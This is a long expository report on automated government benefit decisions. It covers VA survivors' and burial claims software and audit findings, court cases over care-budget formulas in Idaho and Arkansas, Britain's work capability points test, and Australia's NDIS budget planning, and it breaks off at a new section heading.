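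The VA started with the easiest cases in 2014, automatically granting DIC to survivors of veterans who were rated 100 percent disabled when they died. Congress later wrote that process into law, and these survivors do not have to file a formal claim. In November 2019 the VA began automating the harder decision of whether a service-connected condition caused the death. The VA gave this history in its reply to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Staff had told the auditors that automation of the cause-of-death decisions began in May 2020.

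### From the death certificate to the first payment

The software is a rules engine with a document reader attached. It handles a claim in these steps:

1. It scans the application, the death certificate and other documents and extracts data from them, such as the cause of death.
2. It checks whether the claim is of a kind that the rules cover.
3. It applies the rules. One of them, for example, compares the cause of death with the conditions that the VA had already accepted as service-connected.
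4. If the claim meets every rule, the software writes the rating decision, authorizes the payment and produces the decision notice.
5. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, the software sends it to staff at the VA's pension centre in Philadelphia.

In Philadelphia the claim goes through the usual steps, with different people gathering the evidence, deciding the claim and authorizing the payment.

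Many DIC claims require little judgment. If a veteran had a rating for lung cancer and the death certificate lists lung cancer, the main medical question is settled, and the VA already has the veteran's service record. A claim is harder if the veteran had a rating for diabetes and died of a stroke, because someone may have to ask a doctor whether the diabetes led to the stroke.

### Why the software grants claims but does not refuse them

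A survivor who fails one of the rules may still qualify, because the diabetes might have caused the stroke or the scanner might have misread the certificate. Although meeting every rule is good evidence that the VA should pay, failing one shows only that the software could not decide the claim.

A proper denial also takes more work. The VA has a legal duty to help claimants gather evidence, and its denial notice must identify what was missing and what the claimant would need to show. A wrongful denial is the mistake that harms survivors most, and the VA is unlikely to discover it on its own.

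Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, reported that errors in the automated grants might mean that the software also rejects valid claims. Staff decide claims that fail a rule, so an eligible survivor whose claim fails should face a delay rather than lose the benefit. The auditors sampled only grants, so their review does not measure how often the software rejects valid claims.

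However, software on the same platform has refused claims for burial benefits, which help pay for a veteran's burial, a grave and moving the body. The VA has automated these claims since April 2020. The software cannot read an itemised funeral bill, so it is supposed to decide the burial and grave allowances and pass any transport claim to staff. By November 2024, it could pass a claim to staff for any of 98 reasons.

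In January 2023 a new law made many more families eligible for burial transportation benefits. The VA had known for two years that the change was coming, but its pension staff and lawyers both overlooked its full scope until March 2023. The software kept applying the old rules until that August and wrongly denied about 4,000 transportation claims, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates Led to Some Burial Transportation Benefits Being Incorrectly Processed* (2025). The VA finished reviewing some 5,600 cases in February 2024 and had already paid the 4,000 claims before the auditors examined them.

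The software also failed to pay about 1,300 claimants their transport money, a total of roughly $743,000. One of them, a veteran's child, left the transport question blank but enclosed a bill showing a cost of $495. The software paid the burial allowance and never passed the claim to staff. In about 900 more claims, the family ticked "no" to the transport question but enclosed a bill showing they had paid. The VA's manual contained two contradictory instructions for that situation, and the software followed the one that gave the form priority over the bill.

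The auditors estimated that 83 percent of 12,500 automated burial claims contained an error and that 16 percent led to an underpayment. Most of the errors concerned the one benefit that the software was not meant to decide. The software decided about 90 percent of burial allowances and 95 percent of grave allowances correctly. Average processing time fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 in June 2023.

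### What auditors found in 8,100 automatic grants

For the DIC review, the auditors looked at the roughly 8,100 grants the software made from September 2023 to August 2024. They left out grants to survivors of totally disabled veterans, because those don't depend on the cause of death. Early tests had suggested that claims involving high blood pressure were riskier, so the auditors drew two random samples of 80, one of deaths involving high blood pressure and one of all other deaths.

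The available evidence supported most of the grants. Nearly all of the paperwork was defective.

| Fault | Sampled decisions (of 160) | Estimate for all 8,100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | At least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | At least 7,900 |
| Letter did not describe the evidence properly | 145 | At least 7,000 |
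| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Internal code sheet listed items in the wrong order | 134 | About 6,500 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 190 |

Some of these faults matter much more than others. Survivors never see the code sheet, so the order of its entries can hardly hurt them. The VA's own manual required the long explanation, and VA officials told the auditors that human decision-makers often skipped it too. In March 2025, after the auditors raised the matter, the VA dropped the requirement for all survivors' decisions. The auditors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the software cannot identify cases that need a longer one.

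The gaps in the evidence lists matter more. Most rating decisions named only the death certificate, even when the software had probably used other documents, for example to confirm that the claimant was the surviving spouse. The letters used entries such as "The application", with no form number or date of receipt. The date a claim arrives can determine when payments start, so a survivor who suspects the VA has chosen the wrong start date needs the date of receipt to check.

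The nine payments were wrong because the software accepted a death as service-related without proof, did not verify that the claimant was eligible, chose the wrong start date, or left out the extra money owed to a surviving spouse who needs a caregiver.

In one case, the veteran had a service-connected rating for hypertension, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different illness involving high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Nieberg reports that the software approved the claim two days after reviewing the request, and the payments came to $22,692. Nobody asked for a medical opinion, which might have linked the two conditions. The software apparently treated the shared word as a match, which a rating specialist would probably have questioned.

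### Why the auditors reported the lowest plausible figures

The published figure for wrong payments is "at least 2 percent" of decisions, worth at least $2.7 million. The auditors' best single estimate was 418 decisions (about 5 percent), worth $6.7 million.

The difference comes from how little the samples could reveal about a rare error. Hypertension was involved in only about 1,000 of the grants, so each claim in that sample represents about 12 decisions. Each claim in the other sample represents about 89. The auditors did not publish how the nine errors divided between the samples, but only one split produces a total of 418:

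(5 × 12.4) + (4 × 89.1) ≈ 418

Four claims therefore account for about 356 of the estimated 418 decisions. If the auditors had drawn one fewer of these claims, the estimate would have been about 330, and if they had drawn one more, it would have been above 500. The auditors' range is 124 to 713 decisions, and $1.6 million to $11.8 million.

Because the estimate was so uncertain, the auditors reported a lower limit of 189 decisions, calculated so that the true number should be higher about nine times in ten. This figure is sensible for showing that a problem exists, because the VA can't easily argue that it is exaggerated, but someone deciding how much to spend on fixing the software should start from 418 and bear the range in mind. Reporting the lower limit made almost no difference for the faulty paperwork, since the auditors found at least one defect in each of the 160 decisions.

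In its reply to the audit, the VA objected that the auditors had not explained why hypertension claims were "more prone to error". The auditors answered that they had only tested for this and had never concluded it. Five of 80 hypertension claims and four of 80 others had errors, and those rates, about 6 and 5 percent, are far too close to show a difference.

The review also has no matching sample of DIC claims decided by staff, so it cannot show whether the software makes more payment errors than people do. As with the summary sheets, the software gets the simpler claims, so a raw comparison would be biased in its favor.

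### The 98 percent headline

At least 8,000 of 8,100 grants of survivors' benefits, or 98 percent, had one or more legal or procedural faults in the decision or the letter. All of these survivors received the benefit, and the auditors' best estimate is that about 95 percent of them received the right amount. *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, from the public radio station WFDD, is an example of a common misreading of the 98 percent figure.

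WFDD and Nieberg also described the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the figure includes underpayments, such as the missing money for caregivers. The auditors did not publish separate totals for overpayments and underpayments.

Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer whom WFDD interviewed, said that a denial may not be final if its notice lacks a required item, so the claim could still be open and keep its original date. That helps people whom VA staff refused, since the software issues only grants. She also said that if the software paid a survivor by mistake, the VA may propose to end the benefit, and the survivor has limited time to ask for a hearing. She thought the VA was unlikely to demand back money it had paid through its own error.

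### Findings that bind later decisions

A favourable finding is a conclusion of fact or law that supports the claim. In a DIC case, it might be that the veteran had qualifying service, that a service-connected condition caused the death, or that the claimant is an eligible spouse. Under VA regulations, later decision-makers must accept such a finding unless it was a clear and unmistakable error. Federal law requires the notice to identify these findings whether the claim is granted or denied.

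The automated letters had a section headed "Findings of Facts", but it usually referred the survivor to a generic attachment about the legal criteria and did not give the findings in that survivor's case.

A widow who wins DIC may think that her payments should have started a year earlier. If the notice records that she is the eligible surviving spouse, the person who reviews the start date cannot reopen the question of her marriage. Without that record, she may have to prove the marriage again. The omission does no harm when the money first arrives, which may be one reason so few people noticed it.

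Recording the findings would also make the software's mistakes harder to undo. In the pulmonary hypertension case, the letter would have included a finding that the death was service-connected, and the VA would have had to show a clear and unmistakable error to reverse it. The VA therefore has good reason to correct the rule for matching causes of death before adding findings to the letters.

In May 2025 the VA's pension staff agreed with the auditors that the letters did not give proper notice of favourable findings. But in its formal reply in March 2026, the VA said the automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of findings and does not specify whether they belong in the rating decision or the letter. Neither argument explains a letter with no findings about the survivor's case. The VA nevertheless promised to update the letters.

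### A fault reported in 2020 and a checklist that could not find it

In April 2020 a VA analyst reported through the agency's defect-tracking system that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The VA closed the report the same month without changing anything, reasoning that the decision named the certificate and the letter named the application, so together they met the legal requirement. The auditors later reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar faults.

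The VA's quality reviews could not have flagged the problem in the meantime. For claims that staff decide, reviewers use a checklist that covers the summary of evidence, the gathering of evidence and the overall decision. The checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. It had no questions about favourable findings, the dates of the evidence, the explanation or the code sheet. Reviewers could therefore pass a defective letter if the software had followed its instructions. The VA had earlier taken a similar approach to summary sheets, counting them as accurate even when they omitted records the software could not search.

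The VA replied that the two checklists should never be identical, because the one for staff exists to catch differences between people, and a rules engine treats like cases alike. That is a fair reason to check less often, since reviewers do not need to read thousands of letters if every letter comes from the same template. But someone has to compare the template with the law at least once, and again whenever either changes. Reading a single letter carefully in 2020 would have revealed most of the problems the auditors found in 160 letters.

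### What Congress asked for and what the VA told it

The PACT Act, the 2022 toxic exposure law, also required the VA to send Congress a five-year plan for modernising its claims technology. The VA had to describe how it would incorporate the principles for automation listed in section 701(b). Under these principles, automation should make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent. It should draw on information the government already holds, protect privacy, and not shrink the workforce or weaken claimants' rights to due process and notice. The two principles that bear directly on DIC are that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that employees should continue to make the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits.

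The principles come from an earlier House bill. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Bost, told the House in May 2022 that employees should "always make the final decision" on approving claims, according to the Congressional Record's *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act* (2022). The union that represents VA staff took the same view and was urging lawmakers to make sure every claim passes through an employee at some point, Federal News Network reported.

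By then the VA's software was granting DIC claims with no employee involved. On 3 August 2022, a week before the PACT Act became law, the department's lawyers advised that the principles were aspirational because Congress had written "should" and not "must". In their view, section 701(b) required the VA only to describe how it intended to incorporate the principles, and would not stop it from paying certain survivors automatically.

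The Department of Veterans Affairs' *PACT Act 701(b) 5-Year IT Modernization Plan* followed in March 2023. Its section on automation describes software that proposes a decision and a claims processor who reviews it, and a table at the back cites that section for the principle against end-to-end automation. The plan does mention one payment that needs no human decision. When the VA learns of a veteran's death, its systems can send a burial allowance to the surviving spouse, and in fiscal 2021 they made over 19,700 such payments within a day of the VA learning of the death. The plan also lists "Pension Automation" among the systems due for an upgrade. The auditors found no disclosure, in the plan or in a December 2024 supplement, that software was granting DIC claims on its own.

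Tellez (2023), testifying to Congress for the VA that June, similarly called "embracing automated decision support tools" a key principle of section 701(b).

The lawyers' reading is a plausible answer to whether the VA may automate these grants, but it does little to excuse the plan. If the law required only an accurate description, leaving out the clearest exception to two of the principles is a more serious failing. In the VA's defence, Congress had approved automatic DIC for the survivors of totally disabled veterans, so the general idea was not secret.

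The VA also publicized its automation in a May 2025 announcement, *VA announces major survivor benefits reforms*, which reported that the department automates more than 1,000 DIC "payments or adjustments" a day. The 8,100 grants in the review come to about 32 per working day. Unless grants had increased many times over since then, most of the 1,000 must have been adjustments to existing payments or other routine changes.

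### Whether the replacement platform fixed the faults

The auditors recommended that the VA correct the software so that the decisions and letters it produces comply with the law, strengthen the checklist, and ask its lawyers whether the plan sent to Congress met section 701(b). The VA Office of Inspector General closed the second and third recommendations on 8 July 2026. Closing the third shows that the VA consulted its lawyers, but the auditors' entry does not include the lawyers' conclusion.

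The recommendation to correct the software was still open in late August 2026. The VA was moving its survivors' claims to a new system, Smart Pension Automation, which it aimed to launch in April 2026. It planned to add corrections to the letters after the launch, including dates of receipt, better explanations and favourable findings, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. A VA spokesman told Nieberg in May that the department was on track to finish later in the year, but the VA does not appear to have published any test of the new system's letters or payments.

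The VA's record with burial claims is a reason for caution. Staff noticed in August 2022 that the burial letters left out decisions on transport costs, and the VA had still not corrected them in December 2024. The VA's benefit programmes compete each quarter for the same technology staff, and fixing a missing paragraph in a letter is unlikely to take priority over a change that speeds up payment. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its last recommendation on burial claims in September 2025, three years after staff noticed the fault.

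GovCIO Media reported that pending survivors' claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. The VA credits the drop to its use of staff as well as to automation.

### Australia and Canada

The VA relied on interpretation to automate decisions, but Australia's parliament explicitly authorized its veterans agency to do so. The Veterans' Affairs Legislation Amendment (Digital Readiness and Other Measures) Act 2017 lets the agency's senior officials arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the country's veterans' compensation laws. The law treats the program's decision as the official's own, so a named office-holder remains answerable for it, and officials can replace a decision that turns out to be wrong. The power covers decisions in general, whereas the VA's DIC rules confine software to grants.

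The 2017 law did not prevent a backlog. Australia's Royal Commission into Defence and Veteran Suicide reported in 2022 that 41,799 claims were waiting at the end of May that year. The government then paid for about 500 more staff, and the agency reported in early 2024 that it had cleared the backlog, meaning claims it had not yet assigned to anyone. Hiring probably contributed more to that recovery than computer decisions did.

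Canada's veterans department has simplified how it handles hearing loss claims, which are among its most common. Hearing loss suits fixed rules better than most conditions because a test measures it in decibels at set pitches, and the department's guideline sets a threshold for the total loss at four of them. It is harder to determine whether service caused the loss, because age and civilian jobs also damage hearing.

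Canada's auditor general examined disability claims of all kinds in 2022 and found that first-time applicants waited a median of 39 weeks, compared with a standard of 16. The department's data were too poor to show whether its efforts to speed up decisions had worked.

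## Assessing disability by questionnaire and formula

Hearing loss can be measured in decibels, but no instrument measures how much help a person needs to wash, eat or get out of bed. Agencies that pay for such help used to send an assessor to observe, ask questions and decide. At some agencies, the assessor now only fills in a standard questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a care budget, a weekly number of hours or a points score.

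The best evidence comes from Idaho and Arkansas, where disabled people sued over cuts to their home care. Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together, paid for that care. The people who sued had already qualified, so a faulty formula reduced care they relied on.

### From answers to hours

The assessor visits, asks set questions and picks one of a few fixed answers to each. Idaho's form offered four answers for using the toilet: independent, supervision, assistance and total support. Some formulas assign an amount of money to each answer and add them up. Others use the answers to place the person in a tier, and a table gives the hours for that tier.

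Designers can set the amounts by studying past records to see which answers went with higher spending. The formula is a predictive model while they are building it, but the software then applies it like a rules engine.

The agency separately decides how many hours or dollars each tier is worth. A cut can therefore come from a wrong answer, a flaw in the formula or an official's decision to spend less, and the letter shows the same smaller number in each case.

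In a made-up example, an assessor scores a woman from 0 (no help needed) to 4 (someone else does everything) on moving in bed, getting into a chair, using the toilet and eating. A total of 0 to 5 puts her in tier A, 6 to 10 in tier B and 11 to 16 in tier C. A listed medical condition, such as diabetes, moves her up one tier, which is the only way to reach tier D. Tiers A to D provide 10, 20, 32 and 45 hours of help a week. The woman has diabetes and should score 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 11.

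| What happens | Total | Tier from answers | Tier after diabetes | Hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything is correct | 11 | C | D | 45 |
| Assessor enters 2 for the toilet instead of 3 | 10 | B | C | 32 |
| Software leaves out diabetes | 11 | C | C | 32 |
| Both | 10 | B | B | 20 |

A one-point error in her toilet score reduces her weekly hours by 13, and so does the software's failure to count her diabetes. Her daughter could spot the wrong score if she saw the completed form, but not the software error, because the form correctly lists diabetes. The software error would also affect everyone else with diabetes whose tier depended on that diagnosis.

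Tiers also hide some mistakes. If the woman's correct total had been 13, a one-point error would have changed nothing. In a formula that adds up amounts of money, nearly every wrong answer changes the budget, though usually by less than a change of tier would.

### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's programme for adults with developmental disabilities had about 3,600 participants, all of whom qualified for institutional care but had chosen to live at home or in the community. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, variables and starting amount in its budget formula, and many budgets fell. Letters to participants gave the new figure without explaining the drop, according to the legal research service Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeal ruling (Midpage, 2015). In their *Class action complaint*, the plaintiffs alleged cuts of as much as 42 percent.

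The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in January 2012, and the details came out through the lawsuit. Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described them in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016).

The software started everyone from the same figure, called the constant, and adjusted it for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. If the assessor had chosen a living situation that added nothing, her total would have been almost $9,000 a year lower.

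To build the formula, Idaho started with the 2009 and 2010 records of 3,512 participants. Staff discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems. Others contained incomplete or impossible entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. They did not find out why it could not use the rest, but a later analysis showed that those records were missing assessment answers.

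So the formula rested on 21 percent of the original records. (Winmill gave the loss as 66 percent, which appears to leave out the first 1,300.)

The department argued that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. Random losses might not have mattered much, but the department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, which he put down to a change in record-keeping there. Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. Even with better records, a formula fitted to past spending would predict what the state used to pay for people with similar answers. If the state had been paying too little for some of them, the predictions would be too low as well.

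A programme manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants, or 540 people, might need more than the software gave them. The analyst put the figure at up to 10 percent, or 360 people. The department replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that does not help participants whose own budgets are too small.

The department had never checked how many people received too little. It knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had not. The programme manager testified that the department had always meant to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop testing or improving it during the lawsuit.

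Before the department abolished manual review of the software's figures, staff raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the least adequate budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low would have been smaller.

### Why appeals could not correct it

Participants could appeal, but a manager would raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. No regulation defined the phrase, so the two managers who reviewed appeals used their own judgement, and they gave no reasons when they refused an increase. The next stage was a hearing, where the officer could send the case back but not change the budget.

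Few participants could manage this alone. A department service coordinator told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice. As of March 2015, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. The state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals.

Participants also could not copy the main evidence, and the department would not allow it at hearings. This was a booklet of about 20 pages, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised (SIB-R), in which assessors scored each person's abilities and behaviour. Assessors then transferred the scores by hand to worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers, but the publisher feared that wider access would reduce its sales and let people rehearse their answers.

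Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of their property arbitrarily, which violates the constitutional right to due process. He gave the department 90 days to file four plans:

- to let participants see the booklet and use it in an appeal
- to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut
- to define "health and safety" and the documents needed to prove it
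- to improve the formula and test it regularly

He also rejected the department's third attempt at a budget notice because an assessor could have relied on someone else's comments without telling the participant what they were.

He did not forbid formulas or budget limits, and he wrote that he was not demanding perfection. He dismissed a claim that the limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities, and he declined to rule that every cut would put the plaintiffs at serious risk of institutionalization.

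### Ten years without a replacement

Idaho agreed to build a new formula in a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017. The goal was to finish within about two years. The department missed that target and the June 2022 deadline that Winmill set afterward.

According to Winmill's contempt ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three questionnaires, and the department chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version. In 2021 the lawyers asked for its user manual, but the organisation that created the scale refused to release it. Winmill ruled in 2023 that participants must be able to see the manual in some circumstances. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), he wrote that basing budgets on the scale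 while hiding its manual "defies logic". The scale's creator then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

Winmill did not blame the department for choosing a questionnaire with a secret manual, since nobody seems to have foreseen the problem. He held it in contempt for a different delay, though he called the decision close. As a condition of pandemic funding, the federal Medicaid agency had wanted the department to run the old and new questionnaires side by side for a time. The department postponed the new one without looking for money to run both or asking him for more time. He ordered the department to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

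A special master, an outside expert the court appointed in November 2024, is now helping the two sides choose another questionnaire. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as "back to square one".

In the meantime each participant keeps the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* put the number of people affected at about 4,000 and the support that the court's order restored at about $30 million a year, or roughly $7,500 each. Keeping budgets at their highest level protects people well against a bad formula but does not match money to need, because a person whose needs have fallen keeps the old budget and one whose needs have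 risen still has to rely on the old questionnaire or an appeal.

### Arkansas and the missing diabetes

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home help each disabled person received, commonly up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state's ARChoices programme started using a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), which came from interRAI, an international group of health researchers. The software used about 60 items from a much longer questionnaire to sort people into tiers through a kind of flowchart, and each tier had a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer adjust the result. For some people, scoring 3 instead of 4 on one of a few items meant losing dozens of hours a month.

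Under the new system 47 percent of participants lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) put the programme at about 8,800 people, which would mean around 4,000 lost hours. State officials said a substantial share of people gained hours, but the plaintiffs said the state had not produced figures for either group.

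Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, when the state cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. At a federal trial in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had designed the formula, to work out her tier by hand from her assessment. Fries's result differed from the software's. The state admitted the mistake in court and agreed to restore her hours.

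The software company had installed a version of the formula that did not count diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had reduced the hours of about 19 percent of participants. He did not call it an error, since New York used the same version, but he thought the version that counted diabetes was slightly better for Arkansas. The company had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which it acknowledged was a mistake. The miscoding produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours.

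Appeals had not uncovered either problem. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them with Legal Aid's help and on procedural grounds. The court later awarded Jacobs's side $75,780 in legal fees for 378.9 hours of work, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). Few people could pay for that much legal work to check a weekly care allowance.

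### What the Arkansas courts decided

Jacobs won only part of her federal case. The judge found that the state had not properly explained the cut, but he rejected her claim that the state lacked clear standards for setting hours, according to *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. The state had to give her specific written reasons before reducing her care. It promised to do the same for everyone, then went back to using the formula.

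Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, had started that case with Jacobs, but the federal judge dismissed his part because he did not have standing to sue at the time. In January 2017 he and six others sued in state court, arguing that the state had published its new rules without telling the public that a formula would replace the nurses. The plaintiffs' care hours had often fallen by 40 to 56 percent, according to Midpage (2017). They described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing medical care. That November, the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven.

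On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The state brought the formula back through an emergency rule, and a week after his ruling Griffen ordered it to stop again and to explain why he should not hold it in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the resulting contempt order in 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the state appeared to have got round the ruling by "running to the legislature", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

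Griffen's ruling was about public notice, and no Arkansas court found the formula itself unlawful. The state could have kept using a version that left out diabetes if it had given proper notice. In Idaho, by contrast, the judge examined how the state had built its formula and ordered the state to test the result.

Arkansas could not go back to relying on its nurses' judgment, either. A federal official told the state that Medicaid would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

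In 2019 the state moved to a new assessment run by the company Optum. A senior official had promised that anyone eligible before the change would remain eligible. The plaintiffs' lawyers report in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the new system found 30 percent of participants ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. The plaintiffs sued individual officials and settled for almost $500,000 and a better appeals process. Some of the people found ineligible may have been too well to qualify, but a person near the cutoff could now lose all their hours of care because of one wrong answer.

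### The case for consistency

Agencies choose formulas mainly so that people with similar needs get similar help, whoever assesses them. Arkansas argued that letting nurses decide care hours invited favouritism and that the new assessment was "much more objective", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The concern is reasonable, given how widely approval rates once differed among Social Security judges. But people in the Arkansas programme said the state had no evidence that its nurses had been biased.

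A formula assigns the same hours to the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. De Liban said he had found wildly different scores for the same people when their condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens. Arkansas could have tested its assessors' consistency by sending two of them separately to the same people, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

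Tiers can also turn a small disagreement between assessors into a large difference in hours. Two nurses using their own judgment might give the woman in the example 44 and 46 hours. If they fill in the questionnaire instead and differ by one point on the toilet question, she gets 45 hours from one and 32 from the other.

A formula can also make the same error every time, as the Arkansas software did by failing to account for diabetes. The evidence from Idaho and Arkansas supports the fairly narrow claim that formulas remove differences in how assessors turn needs into hours. It does not show that the hours are closer to what people need, and in Idaho the department's own estimates suggested that they were too low for one person in every seven to ten.

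Fries has advised agencies to let people in an existing programme keep their hours or to change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the result. He said Arkansas had not listened. Nebraska has since had a similar experience with an interRAI assessment, which lowered the funding levels of nearly 600 people, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. One of them, Doug, had received one-to-one care at his day programme for 20 years, and an aide had helped him bowl every Monday until the cut, after which he sat at the side and watched.

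Fries accepts that most people could not follow his formula and doesn't think it matters. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said. Richard Eppink, who ran the Idaho case for the ACLU, disagreed, arguing that a formula does not serve its purpose if nobody can explain it to the people it affects.

The faults in the two states suggest that recipients need to see their answers and that someone independent needs to see the formula. A family can check the answers without any mathematics, but checking the formula took an expert, who in Arkansas was the man who had designed it. Fries's comparison with a washing machine is not quite fair, because the owner of a faulty machine can take it to another repairer, while a recipient has no similar way to get a faulty formula fixed.

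### The British points test

The United Kingdom introduced the Work Capability Assessment in October 2008 to decide whether illness or disability limits a person's ability to work. The law lists activities such as walking, using the hands and coping with change, and gives points for each level of difficulty. A claimant normally needs 15 points. Someone who cannot walk or wheel themselves more than 50 metres gets 15 for that alone, while someone who can manage 50 metres but not 100 gets 9, so an assessor's estimate of the distance can settle the claim.

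Nurses, doctors and physiotherapists working for the contractor Atos carried out the assessments with a program called LIMA (Logic Integrated Medical Assessment). They picked phrases from menus to describe the claimant's day and the examination, and the program assembled them into a report. It could also suggest a matching level of difficulty. Stock phrases made reports quicker to write and easier to read than handwriting, but they also made it hard to tell whether a sentence recorded something the claimant had said or was the nearest option on the menu. For instance, a note that somebody watches television could be used as evidence that they can sit comfortably for an hour.

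Malcolm Harrington, an occupational health specialist whom the government appointed to review the test, recommended in 2010 that every report include a personal summary in plain English. He also found that the officials who formally decided claims tended to follow the contractor's advice. The government accepted his recommendations.

In the early years tribunals found for the claimant in about four appeals in ten. By 2019 the figure for Employment and Support Allowance, the benefit the test was designed for, was about three-quarters. The rise does not show that assessments got worse, because from 2013 claimants had to ask for an internal reconsideration before they could appeal, which changed the mix of cases that reached a tribunal. Tribunals also hear from the claimant in person and often see new evidence. Still, such a high figure means that many people scored too low at the assessment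 or could not get the right evidence to the official. How much LIMA contributed is unknown, because nobody compared its reports with reports written without it.

Atos left the contract in 2015, and since 2024 four companies have each covered part of the country. In March 2025 the government proposed abolishing the Work Capability Assessment in 2028 and relying on the assessment for another benefit, Personal Independence Payment, which also gives points for a list of activities. The answers would still come from an assessor's report. Newer software could draft that report from a recording of the interview, and a claimant who received both could check the report against the recording, which was not possible with LIMA's menus.

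### Australia's computer-generated budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for more than 700,000 people with permanent disabilities. The agency that runs it planned to introduce "independent assessments", in which contracted health professionals would use standard questionnaires to help set the budgets of people they did not know. Disability groups opposed the plan, and critics called it "robo-planning", after Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated debt scheme. Ministers dropped the plan in July 2021.

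The idea has returned in a different form, which the government calls new framework planning. Planners currently build a budget from the individual supports they consider reasonable and necessary. Under the new system, a trained assessor holds a structured conversation with the participant and writes a report, and the agency uses a method set out in rules to calculate one total budget from the report. The assessor's questionnaire is based on I-CAN, an Australian tool for measuring how much support a person needs. The agency argues in the NDIS publication *A new way of planning* that the change will make budgets fairer and more consistent.

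Accounts differ on what staff may do with the result. Guardian Australia (2025) reported from an internal briefing that a computer program would generate the plans, that staff would have no discretion to amend them and that the change would significantly affect participants' rights to appeal. The agency promises that real people will always approve plans. Both accounts could be true if staff can approve a budget but not change it. They could then hold back an obviously wrong budget, but could not add ten hours for a need the questionnaire missed.

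The Australian government asked for views on the rules in early 2026. *New framework planning* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of the feedback, reports that participants did not understand how I-CAN scores would feed into budgets. People with Disability Australia (PWDA 2026) complained that the consultation papers gave no details of possible changes to the budget method. The autism organisation Amaze (2026) objected that nobody had yet tested the assessment tool's validity with autistic people. These comments concern a plan, so there are no results yet like those from Idaho and Arkansas, but Idaho's trouble also began with a method that the people affected could not see.

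Guardian Australia had reported a start from mid-2026. The agency says the introduction will be phased and many participants will notice no change for some time. That follows Fries's advice to go slowly, and it would let the government compare the calculated budgets with existing plans before most people depend on them.

The consultation also covered replacement assessments, in which the agency has a participant assessed again. A second assessment would help if the first assessor had entered a wrong answer, but not if the formula leaves out the participant's condition, because the software would ignore the condition again even if the new assessor recorded it correctly.

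## Choosing whose benefits to recheck and recovering debts

The formulas in Idaho and Arkansas reduced care that people already relied on. Agencies can do similar harm when they recheck someone's benefits or ask for money back. They can't reassess everyone every year, so they use software to pick cases. Staff at SSA and its French and British counterparts then check those cases. But in Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government treated a computer calculation as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

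### Who gets a full medical review

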